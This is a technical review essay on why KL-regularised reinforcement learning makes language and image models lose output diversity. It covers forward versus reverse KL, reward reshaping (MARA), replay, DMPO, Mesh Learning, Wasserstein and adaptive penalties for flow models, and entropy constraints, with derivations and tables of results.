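Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a language model's outputs less diverse. Many others have since found the same, mostly without explaining it. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) assume unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation, and conclude that with common settings the penalised objective often has no diverse solution.

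The main tool GX-Chen and colleagues use is a formula that gives the target's log odds between two answers by adding the reward gap divided by $\beta$ to the reference model's log odds. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value the researchers describe as common, the log odds are 100 nats, so the higher-reward answer is about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other under the target. A learned reward model could easily give rewards that differ by 0.1 to two answers that a person would consider equally good.

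*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the model cannot collapse to a narrow distribution, because the target gives every output some probability if the reference model does. The premise is correct, but a positive probability can be far too small to matter. At $\beta = 0.02$, answer A in the example keeps a probability of about $2\times10^{-21}$.

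The figure of $10^{43}$ applies at the optimum, which few runs would reach, because a run with a very weak penalty usually ends long before the penalty balances the reward. Training moves the model toward that optimum, so stopping early gives a less extreme model.

Outputs with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a target distribution multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. A correct answer that the pretrained model rarely gives will not meet that standard, however long training lasts. But the objective preserves the pretrained model's imbalance among correct answers without making it worse, so "collapse" fits this case less well than the case of unequal rewards.

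### Where the preference flips

When one output has the higher reward and another is more likely under the reference model, the two are equally likely under the target at exactly one penalty strength:

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log p_0(y_1)-\log p_0(y_2)}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues check this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two regions of high reward. The first region has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log probability of −4.05. The second has a reward of 1.0 but a reference log probability of −5.95. The favoured region should therefore flip at $\beta = 0.25/1.90$, or about 0.13, according to the formula. The trained distribution switched from favouring the first region to the second between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

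The probabilities of the two outputs are within a factor of two of each other only in a narrow range of $\beta$, from about 0.10 to 0.21. At $\beta = 0.01$, the better output is ten billion times as likely as the other. In the four-output example, C and D are equally likely at $\beta = 0.091$, while B and D are equally likely at 0.28. Because each pair balances at a different $\beta$, a developer with many good outputs cannot balance all of them by tuning $\beta$.

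### Forward KL leads to a different target

Forward and reverse KL lead to the same fit when a model is flexible enough to match both peaks of a two-peaked distribution. Forward KL is a natural replacement for reverse KL because it has a reputation for covering everything the reference model does, but GX-Chen and colleagues trace that reputation to fitting a single-peaked model, such as a bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks.

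In penalised training, the choice of direction changes what the model is fitting. Maximising $\sum_x p(x)r(x) + \beta\sum_x p_0(x)\log p(x)$, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, requires $r(x) + \beta\,p_0(x)/p(x)$ to be the same for every output. Calling that constant $\Lambda$ gives the target under a forward penalty:

$$p(x) = \frac{\beta\,p_0(x)}{\Lambda - r(x)}, \qquad \Lambda > \max_x r(x).$$

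As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of a low-reward output now falls in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially in $1/\beta$. This decline is slower, but probability still concentrates, and at $\beta = 0.001$ D has 99.7% of it in the four-output example. Equal rewards give equal denominators, so tied outputs keep their reference odds, as they do under reverse KL.

A forward penalty can even give less variety for the same reward. With a forward penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ and a reverse penalty at $\beta = 0.143$, the mean reward in the example is about 0.907 in both cases:

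| Penalty | A | B | C | D | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.3% | 6.8% | 55.6% | 37.3% | 55% |
| Forward KL | 5.0% | 5.9% | 14.1% | 75.1% | 41% |

The forward penalty covers more of the reference model's outputs, but it mainly covers A, the answer with no reward. To offset this and still reach the same mean reward, the model has to give D most of the probability. Other reference models and rewards would give different results, so the example shows only that coverage is not guaranteed.

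GX-Chen and colleagues also warn that the gradient of the forward-penalised objective is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so intuitions about fitting by forward KL do not carry over. They add that a forward penalty has no term for outputs that the reference model never produces, so the optimum can give some of these outputs probability if they have the highest reward. In the published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they conclude that both forward and reverse penalties tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region under common settings.

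### Changing the rewards to balance the target

The break-even formula suggests a remedy. If the developer can adjust rewards, each good output can receive exactly the reward that makes it as likely as the others. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of samples it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ above which an output counts as good. This can be a fixed number or a high percentile of the rewards in the batch.
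2. Among the good samples, pick the one that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor, $z$.
3. Replace the reward of every good sample $y$ with $r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log p_0(z) - \log p_0(y)\big)$.
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual, with the same penalty.

The adjustment gives a good output a higher reward the rarer it is under the reference model. Putting the new reward into the target gives $p_0(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = p_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$, which does not depend on $y$, so all good outputs become equally likely. In the four-output example with $\beta = 0.02$ and a threshold of 0.9, the ordinary target is 98% D. MARA uses C as the anchor and lowers D's reward from 1.0 to 0.922, which makes the target half C and half D. The mean original reward falls from 0.998 to 0.95.

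That loss occurs because MARA ignores every difference in reward above the threshold. A second drawback seems more serious when the reward is imperfect. For samples above the threshold, MARA in effect calculates the penalty from the anchor's reference probability instead of the sample's own, so an implausible text that the reward model wrongly scores highly is no longer penalised for being implausible. If a thousand such texts cleared the threshold alongside one sound answer, the target would give them 99.9% of the probability. MARA also balances probability across individual texts, not ideas, so an idea with many possible wordings gets a larger share.

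Sinha and colleagues also think the objective itself should produce diversity. They argue that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. Their inverse probability scaling makes the optimum proportional to reward, so the penalty only has to set a point between that optimum and the reference model.

### How MARA performed

In the first test, a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5, had to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Any correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1. With the ordinary penalty, at strengths from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the original model already preferred. With MARA, in many runs the model learned the format and still gave the two answers about equally often.

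This result supports MARA more than it supports the theory behind it. When rewards are tied, the ordinary target keeps the original model's odds of answering 1 rather than 2, so it cannot explain why some runs settled on the less likely answer. It seems more likely that drift and gradient feedback narrowed the model to one of two equally good answers, and that the penalty was too weak to correct this.

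In the second test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, using a learned reward model. They then drew ten responses to each of a separate set of open-ended prompts and scored them with a different reward model. RLOO, in the table, is a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO and is the method they added MARA to.

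| Model | Training reward | Separate reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct responses out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

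MARA with forward KL did best on the separate reward, variety of wording and number of distinct responses. The standard errors on the number of distinct responses are about 0.25, so its lead there is only suggestive, and MARA with reverse KL is indistinguishable from the original model on that measure. Variety of meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the responses, fell in every trained model, most under MARA with reverse KL, even though variety of wording rose in all of them.

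The third test was to design drug-like molecules, with REINVENT as the baseline and a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein with whether a chemist could plausibly make the molecule. A stricter version allowed only one common type of reaction.

| Task and reward threshold | Good molecules: REINVENT | Good molecules: MARA | Structural groups: REINVENT | Structural groups: MARA |
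|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 67 | 59 |
| Standard, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 | 6 |
| One reaction type, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 | 36 |
| One reaction type, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 8 | 8 |

MARA found 4% to 12% more good molecules, but they did not come from more structural groups. The gain in numbers also depends on a REINVENT parameter called sigma, and the table uses only one value of it. Across all three values tested, MARA found more molecules in nine of twelve comparisons and fewer in the other three, and many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. MARA is a modest improvement here, and the clearest evidence for it is still the task with two possible answers.

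### A penalty preserves only the variety that the reference has

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a setting small enough to analyse. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a random network of 100 nodes and counted the distinct correct routes among 100 attempts at each problem. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but eventually gave only one route for each. Its accuracy on new problems began to fall as variety disappeared. Stronger penalties preserved more routes but lowered training accuracy.

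On one account, the penalty stops valid steps from becoming very rare, but it also stops valid steps that the original model seldom took from becoming common. This would explain why researchers disagree about the penalty, since it would help when the original model is already capable and hinder when that model is weak.

d'Aliberti and colleagues found both effects in language models in October 2026. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task with several correct solutions each, and a program that identifies which solution the model gave. They measure variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each kind of task with three algorithms and no reference penalty, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 cases. On the Python tasks, the model had solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training,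 and in the worst case solved only 22 that way afterwards.

They then trained a smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model using KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.3. They compared these penalties with replay, their own remedy, which stores one example of each correct solution the model has found and keeps training on all of them equally. The table shows results for the strongest penalty on two of the tasks. In PantryPlan, the model must find a set of ingredients that meets nutritional limits, and in MathIR, it must find a sequence of algebraic steps that solves an equation.

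| Task | Method | Chance that two correct answers differ | At least one of eight attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, $\beta = 0.3$ | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 55.7% | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty, $\beta = 0.3$ | 9.9% | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 3.9% | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the penalty was better on both measures. The untrained model already gave different solutions 91% of the time, so staying close to it preserved much of that variety. On MathIR, the penalty kept little variety and left the model failing most problems. Replay is a different method, so the gap between 20.7% and 81.6% can't be attributed to the penalty alone. In a separate tuning experiment, two ordinary runs without replay averaged 46% on MathIR, which suggests that the penalty reduced performance considerably.

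The formula for the target indicates how this could happen. With rewards of 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.3 lets the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of at most $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28. If the original model is right once in a thousand attempts, the target is right 2.7% of the time and solves about 20% of such problems within eight attempts. A penalty this strong is harmless only when the original model already succeeds often.

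Averaged over the three tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the untrained model's variety, a penalty strong enough to match replay's variety gave lower accuracy than replay. The penalty did better on the Python tasks, as it did on PantryPlan. Replay can preserve only solutions the model has found at least once, and it needs a program that can tell solutions apart, which an ordinary answer key can't do.

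### The case for other divergences

*The Choice of Divergence* recommends forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each model with the average of the two. It describes these as a "rehearsal mechanism" and reports less forgetting of other skills and better results on mathematics and database queries, whether the model gets one attempt or many.

The rehearsal argument survives the objections of GX-Chen and colleagues better than the argument about coverage does. The gradient of a forward KL penalty is

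$$\nabla_\theta \sum_x p_0(x)\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

which is the gradient of ordinary training on samples from the reference model. A reverse KL penalty averages over the trained model's samples, so an answer that the model has stopped giving no longer contributes to it. Under a forward penalty, the reference model keeps supplying that answer. The two penalties specify the same odds for tied outputs, but the forward one may be better at correcting drift away from those odds. This advantage depends on actually drawing samples from the reference model, as *The Choice of Divergence* does. GRPO's usual penalty has a forward-KL gradient for each token but estimates it from the trained model's own samples, so it lacks this benefit.

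In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that reverse KL is the root cause of collapse. They argue that GRPO implicitly minimises a reverse KL divergence to a distribution proportional to $e^{r(x)/\alpha}$, in the limit $\alpha \to 0$. But in that limit the distribution puts all its probability on the highest-reward output, or outputs if several tie. Fitting it by forward KL would produce the same collapse, so the small $\alpha$ explains more of the collapse than the direction of the KL does.

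Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, uses a much larger $\alpha$. For each prompt it draws a group of answers and computes a target share for each, proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. It then computes the model's share for each answer from the average log probability per token, and adds the squared differences between the two to GRPO's loss. They avoided forward KL itself because its gradient can explode when the model gives an answer a very low probability. The best values of $\alpha$ were around 1, with rewards between 0 and 1.1, so the best answer's target share is at most about three times the worst answer's. A target that flat would encourage variety under almost any measure of distance.

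Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, and scored each solution as a percentage of a good reference solution. DMPO averaged 43.9% on problems in text and 43.1% on problems in pictures, while GRPO averaged 40.1% and 38.4%. DMPO also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% to 44.5%. Li and colleagues infer from these quality scores that the model explored more. They also report that DMPO ended with lower entropy than GRPO, which they interpret as confident reasoning. The results are good evidence that DMPO finds better solutions, but they do not establish that its solutions are more varied.

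### When one strategy works more often than another

The problem of small reward gaps can arise in mathematics even though an answer checker gives every correct answer the same reward. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group a model's attempts into strategies, defined as sets of attempts that an update tends to strengthen or weaken together. They find that these strategies correspond roughly to recognisable methods of solution. One method usually succeeds more often than another, so the strategies have different average rewards.

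They then prove that a fixed KL or JS penalty cannot rule out collapse onto one strategy. For any level of concentration below 100%, the optimum is at least that concentrated once the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ is large enough. For reverse KL, this follows from the log-odds formula. For forward KL, it follows because $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward, so all the strategies except the best have a combined probability below $\beta$ divided by the reward gap.

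The two directions of KL differ in how weak the penalty must be before the target distribution concentrates on one strategy. Suppose two strategies start out equally likely and their success rates differ by 0.1. Under reverse KL, the better one makes up 99% of the target distribution when $\beta$ falls to 0.022. Under forward KL, this happens at 0.002. Forward KL therefore has the advantage of tolerating a weaker penalty, although the target still concentrates if the penalty is weak enough. The theorem is also conditional, despite its name, "Failure of Divergence Regularization". For any given gap in success rates, a strong enough penalty does prevent concentration, but it reduces reward as the trade-off curve describes.

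Huang and colleagues focus mainly on a later and more damaging event, in which accuracy rises for a while and then drops abruptly. They attribute the drop to the loss of strategies that the model still needs for other problems. GRPO and two of its variants eventually failed this way on problems from the 2026 AIME competition, as did GRPO with a KL or JS penalty.

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has another language model write four short descriptions of possible methods for each training problem. The model in training attempts the problem with each description, and a balancing term slows the strategies that have grown fastest relative to the pretrained model. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, average accuracy over four attempts was:

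| Method | AIME 2026 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 81.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 82.2% |
| GRPO with JS penalty | 40.0% | 81.8% |
| GRPO with method descriptions only | 43.3% | 81.6% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 86.8% |

The descriptions alone made no difference to GRPO, so the improvement seems to depend on the balancing term. That term compares each strategy's growth with that of the others, so it restrains only changes in their relative shares. An ordinary KL penalty restrains every departure from the reference model, including an improvement in all the strategies at once.

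## Anchoring image models built on diffusion and flow matching

A KL penalty is easy to estimate for language models because they give a probability for every token. Common image models don't give the probability of a finished picture, so researchers have looked for other ways to measure how far a model has moved from its reference.

### Two ways of turning noise into pictures

To train a diffusion model, developers gradually add random noise to pictures until only noise is left, and a network learns at each noise level which direction leads back toward realistic pictures. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in that direction, usually adding a little fresh noise at each step. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) treats this as a continuous random process.

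Flow matching joins random noise $z$ to a training picture $x$ with a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)z + tx$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The velocity along this line is constant and equals $x - z$. A network $v(x_t, t)$ learns to predict that velocity from $x_t$ and $t$ alone. Many lines can pass through the same point, so it learns the average of their velocities. To generate a picture, the model starts from new noise and follows $v$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$. In the standard version, all the randomness comes from the starting noise. Stable Diffusion 3 is a flow-matching model.

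### Why the KL divergence is expensive

In a diffusion model, many paths lead to the same picture, and the picture's probability is the total over all of them. Nobody can compute that total exactly, although there are cheap bounds that add up one term per step. In a flow model, only one path leads to each picture, but the probability density also depends on how much the flow has stretched or squeezed space along the way:

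$$\log p(x) = \log g(z) - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt.$$

Here $g$ is the density of the starting noise, and the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v$ is the local rate of expansion. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the divergence is a sum of 3,072 derivatives at every step. Fan and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which estimates this sum from random probes but still requires simulating the whole path and differentiating the network along it. Computing a KL divergence also requires the reference model's density for the same picture, which means running the reference flow backwards as well.

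### Penalising how far pictures move

Fan and colleagues avoid the calculation by using a different distance. The Wasserstein-2 (W2) distance measures how far one model's outputs would have to move to become the other's. Pair each output $x$ of the first model with an output $y$ of the second, using up both distributions exactly, and choose the pairing with the smallest average squared distance:

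$$W_2^2(p,q) = \min_{\text{pairings}} \mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^2.$$

W2 and KL penalise collapse differently. Suppose the reference model's outputs follow a bell curve of width 1, and training shrinks the width to 0.01 without moving the centre. The reverse KL is then 4.1 nats and grows without limit as the width approaches zero. The squared W2 distance is 0.98 and never exceeds 1, however much the width shrinks. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the W2 penalty even for complete collapse onto one picture.

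The two penalties also differ in how they move probability between groups of similar pictures. Maximising average reward minus $\alpha W_2^2$ exactly would move each picture $x$ from the reference model to the picture $y$ that maximises $r(y) - \alpha\|x-y\|^2$. A group would therefore move entirely to a better one if the gain in reward exceeded $\alpha$ times the squared distance, and would otherwise stay where it is. A KL penalty ignores distance and shifts probability gradually from one group to the other.

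The W2 distance is also hard to compute, so Fan and colleagues derive an upper bound. Start both models from the same noise and let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between their paths. The gap grows because the two velocity fields differ at the same point, and because the second model's velocity also differs between the two points. If that second difference is at most $L$ times the gap, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\Delta_t\| \le \|v_1 - v_2\| + L\|\Delta_t\|.$$

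Solving this inequality, squaring and averaging over the starting noise gives

$$W_2^2 \le e^{2L}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\|v_1(x_t,t)-v_2(x_t,t)\|^2\,dt,$$

because pairing pictures that share their starting noise is one of the allowed pairings, and the best pairing can only be closer. The bound can be very loose. With $L=5$, the factor in front is about 22,000. But the integral is easy to estimate, since it needs only the two networks' outputs at sampled points.

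Each round draws pictures $x$ from the current model and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(x)\,\|v(x_t,t)-(x-z)\|^2 + \alpha\,\|v(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary flow matching loss with each image weighted by $w(x)=e^{\tau r(x)}$. The second is the integral from the bound, with the constant factor absorbed into the penalty coefficient $\alpha$.

### Does the penalty keep pace with the reward?

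Without the second term, repeated rounds collapse onto the best picture. Fan and colleagues argue that the penalty prevents this, and give a formula for the model after $N$ rounds:

$$p_N(x) \propto p_0(x)\exp\Big(\tau N r(x) - \gamma\alpha\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} D_n(x)\Big).$$

After $n$ rounds, $D_n(x)$ is the average squared difference between the current and reference velocities along lines leading to $x$. The constant $\gamma$ is positive, but its value is unspecified.

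The reward term grows in proportion to $N$, so the penalty must grow just as fast to counter it. It does if $D_n(x)$ settles at some value $D(x)$. The exponent is then roughly $N(\tau r(x) - \gamma\alpha D(x))$, which Fan and colleagues interpret as training on an adjusted reward. But $N$ still multiplies the adjusted reward, so the model would collapse onto the picture that maximises it. If the reward adds 0.1 to the log odds between two pictures each round and the penalty removes 0.06, the odds still grow 55-fold in 100 rounds. Collapse stops only if the adjusted reward becomes equal across the remaining pictures, as it does under a KL penalty. Fan and colleagues do not show that $D_n$ has the same effect.

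The formula's derivation is also weak. It assumes a trained model generates each picture with probability proportional to the exponential of minus the training loss on that picture, which does not follow from minimising squared error. It then assumes the flow-matching loss is constant or negligible, but even a perfect model has a substantial loss, because lines with different velocities cross at the same point.

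A direct calculation gives better support for the claim. At each point, the velocity that minimises the penalised loss is

$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{\bar w\,v_w + \alpha\,v_{\text{ref}}}{\bar w+\alpha},$$

where $v_w$ is the velocity that reward weighting alone would produce and $\bar w$ is the average weight of the pictures whose lines pass through that point. The penalty therefore mixes a fraction $\lambda = \alpha/(\bar w+\alpha)$ of the reference velocity back in each round.

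We start again with the bell curve of width 1 and place the highest reward at its centre. We assume each round of weighting adds 1 to $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the width. Without a penalty, the width is 0.14 after 50 rounds and keeps shrinking. If $\lambda$ has the same value everywhere, averaging the velocities averages the logarithms of the widths, and the width settles at 0.34 for $\lambda = 5\%$ and at 0.79 for $\lambda = 50\%$. In this simple case, even a small $\lambda$ prevents complete collapse.

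However, $\lambda$ depends on the size of the weights. Adding a positive constant to every reward does not affect reward weighting alone, but here it increases every weight relative to $\alpha$, which weakens the penalty. In the Stable Diffusion 3 experiments, $\tau = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and rewards are around 30, so $\lambda$ is roughly 3% to 5%. In an experiment on handwritten digits with $\tau = 10$, a good picture would have a weight of about 22,000, while $\alpha$ is at most 0.8. If the code used the weights as written, the penalty would have had almost no effect on good pictures.

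### Evidence from digits, small photographs and Stable Diffusion 3

The digits experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals. The reward was a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that it was odd. Reward came close to its maximum of 1 at every setting of $\alpha$ shown, from 0 to 0.8. Fan and colleagues conclude that higher values of $\alpha$ preserved more diversity, but they support this only with sample images and report no measure of diversity.

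For CIFAR-10, the reward favoured images that compress into small files. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the final reward fell and the model stayed closer to the reference. These results appear as plotted points, with distance estimated from the upper bound. Since the penalty acts directly on that estimate, the plots show that $\alpha$ controls the distance as intended. The claim about diversity again depends on judging images by eye.

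The experiments on Stable Diffusion 3 do include numbers. The reward was the CLIP score, a neural network's estimate of how well a picture matches its prompt. One prompt was "a cat in the sky", which the original model handled badly. Diversity is the average distance between pictures in CLIP's internal representation, and each figure is an average over 64 samples:

| Method | CLIP score | Diversity |
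|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.69 | 4.78 |
| Reward weighting | 33.63 | 3.47 |
| Reward weighting with W2 penalty | 35.46 | 4.21 |
| RAFT (filtering) | 29.30 | 2.05 |
| RAFT with W2 penalty | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT, a related method | 29.32 | 3.26 |
| ReFT with W2 penalty | 32.03 | 3.63 |

The penalty recovered a little over half of the diversity lost to reward weighting. Plain reward weighting still kept 73% of the original diversity score, on a scale where a model that always produced the same image would score zero, although Fan and colleagues describe the unpenalised methods as producing nearly identical images. RAFT, the filtering method of Dong and colleagues, came closer to collapse than plain reward weighting did.

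The penalty also raised the CLIP score for all three methods. At the exact optimum, a penalty can only lower the reward, so the unpenalised runs must not have reached their optimum. One likely reason is that they lost variety early, which left later rounds with fewer differences to select from. The table does not show how much the scores vary between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

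### Adjusting the penalty picture by picture

A follow-up with the same first author was less favourable to the fixed W2 penalty. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, report that it "exhibits significant diversity collapse". Their alternative, ADRPO, relaxes the penalty for good pictures and tightens it for bad ones. It computes each picture's advantage $A$, its reward minus the average for the same prompt, and limits $A$ to between −1 and 1. The loss for one picture is

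$$A\,\|v-(x-z)\|^2 + (\beta_0 - A)\,\|v-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2,$$

with $\beta_0 = 1$ in the image experiments. The penalty coefficient therefore ranges from 0 for the best pictures to 2 for the worst. A negative $A$ also pushes the model away from bad pictures, as in a policy gradient.

Expanding the squares shows that this rule does more than relax a constraint. The two coefficients always add up to $\beta_0$, so the loss for a single picture has its minimum at

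$$v = v_{\text{ref}} + \frac{A}{\beta_0}\big((x-z) - v_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

ADRPO thus starts from the reference velocity and corrects it in proportion to the advantage. If all the pictures for a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the loss trains the model to match the reference. If the penalty were fixed at 1, the squared terms would cancel for a picture with $A=-1$, and its loss would have no minimum.

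Fan, Wei and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 3, again with the CLIP score as the reward. ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, took no part in training. DPO learns from a fixed set of picture pairs in which one is preferred to the other. The ranges for diversity are standard errors over three runs:

| Method | CLIP score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
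| Original model | 29.27 | 5.08 ± 0.52 | 0.97 |
| RAFT | 29.35 | 1.85 ± 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Reward weighting with fixed W2 penalty | 31.42 | 3.86 ± 0.37 | 1.22 |
| DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 ± 0.46 | 1.48 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 ± 0.47 | 1.61 |

With the fixed penalty, the model kept 76% of the original diversity, compared with 88% in the earlier paper. ADRPO kept all of it and scored highest on both rewards. Its advantage in diversity over the fixed penalty is about twice the combined standard error, while its advantage over DPO is well within the noise. The comparison also doesn't isolate the adaptive penalty's contribution, because ADRPO also replaced the positive weights with signed advantages.

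Fan, Wei and colleagues isolated the penalty better in an experiment on audio questions, where they kept GRPO's usual policy-gradient term and replaced only its fixed KL coefficient of 0.04 with $0.04 - A$. Accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 74.2% to 76.0%. They normally limit $A$ to ±0.04 so that the coefficient cannot become negative. Doubling the limit allows a coefficient of −0.04, which rewards the model for moving away from the reference on its best answers, and accuracy was still 75.7%. They did not measure the diversity of the answers in this test.

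### A KL penalty on whole denoising paths

When a model adds fresh noise at every step, there is an affordable way to keep the KL divergence. Instead of comparing finished pictures, a developer can compare the entire paths that lead to them. Suppose fine-tuning adds a correction $u_t$ to the direction of each step and leaves the noise level $\sigma_t$ alone. Over a short time $dt$, both models then make a bell-shaped random move with variance $\sigma_t^2\,dt$, and the centres of the two moves differ by $u_t\,dt$. The KL divergence between two such moves is $|u_t|^2dt/2\sigma_t^2$. Adding up the steps gives the objective that Tang analyses, following a 2024 proposal by Uehara and colleagues:

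$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^T \frac{|u_t|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,dt - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new starting noise}\,\|\,\text{original starting noise}).$$

This is a problem in stochastic control, which studies how to steer a random process with the smallest penalty for steering. The penalty resembles Fan and colleagues', because both average a squared change in direction. But this one divides the change by the noise level, so it becomes infinite for a flow model that adds no noise during generation.

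Tang proves that the optimum multiplies the probability of every path by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescales. The final images then follow exactly the target distribution of an ordinary KL penalty, and the model can sample from it in a single pass. The best correction at each step points toward positions from which high-reward images are more likely.

To reach this target, training has to change the distribution of the starting noise as well as the steps. Some noise values are more likely to lead to high-reward pictures, and training must raise their probability in proportion to the average of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ over the pictures they would produce. If a developer leaves the starting noise unchanged, Tang's formulas imply that the steps can correct only the mix of pictures produced from each noise value.

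Suppose there are two equally likely noise values. The first leads to a good picture, A, 90% of the time and to a bad one otherwise. The second leads to a different good picture, B, 10% of the time and to a bad one otherwise. Good pictures earn 1, bad ones earn 0, and $\beta = 0.5$:

| | Picture A | Picture B | Bad pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 45.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Exact target | 79.3% | 8.8% | 11.9% |
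| Optimum with unchanged starting noise | 49.3% | 22.5% | 28.2% |

Leaving the noise unchanged produces more bad pictures and lowers the odds between two equally good ones from 9:1 to about 2:1. In this example, the error happens to increase variety among the good pictures. The error disappears when the steps add so much noise that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting point.

Tang's paper contains no experiments, and its extension to other divergences is less convincing. For forward KL, it defines the fine-tuned distribution as proportional to $p_0(x)/r(x)$, which makes high-reward images less likely, whereas the actual optimum under a forward KL penalty makes them more likely.

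### Constant entropy and shrinking variety

Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to flow models by adding noise to each generation step, so that each step has a probability that a policy gradient can use. Adding an entropy bonus for these steps might seem a natural way to protect variety, but *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) shows that the entropy cannot change. Each step is a bell-shaped move in $d$ dimensions with an entropy of

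$$H_t = \frac d2\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,dt\big).$$

The network controls only the centre of the move, which does not appear in the entropy formula. The entropy therefore depends only on the noise schedule, which developers choose in advance.

The finished pictures can still become much less varied. Suppose a one-dimensional model starts from noise with a spread of 1 and takes a single step that adds noise with a spread of 0.1. If the step is centred on the current position, the outputs have a spread of about 1. If training centres it on zero wherever the model starts, the outputs have a spread of 0.1. The step has the same entropy in both cases. In general, the entropy of a path equals the entropy of the finished picture plus the entropy of the route taken to it. If this total is fixed and the pictures become less varied, the routes to each picture must become more varied.

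*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* attributes the collapse to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL, but its derivation suggests a simpler explanation. The target for each update is the previous model multiplied by $e^{A}$ and rescaled. This is one round of exponential reward weighting, and repeating it concentrates probability whatever the direction of the KL.

A KL penalty can help where an entropy bonus can't, because the KL divergence between two steps depends on the distance between their centres. The paper tested this on FLUX.1-dev, a large flow model, using PickScore, a learned model of human preferences, as the reward. It generated 30 pictures for each of 400 prompts. The quality and diversity figures below average six measures each, after rescaling every measure so that the worst method in the full comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1:

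| Method | PickScore | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.226 | 0.000 | 0.753 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.685 | 0.047 |
| Flow-GRPO with entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.247 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.319 | 0.599 |
| Perceptual entropy, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.842 | 0.626 |
| Perceptual entropy, weight 0.10 | 0.233 | 0.468 | 0.989 |

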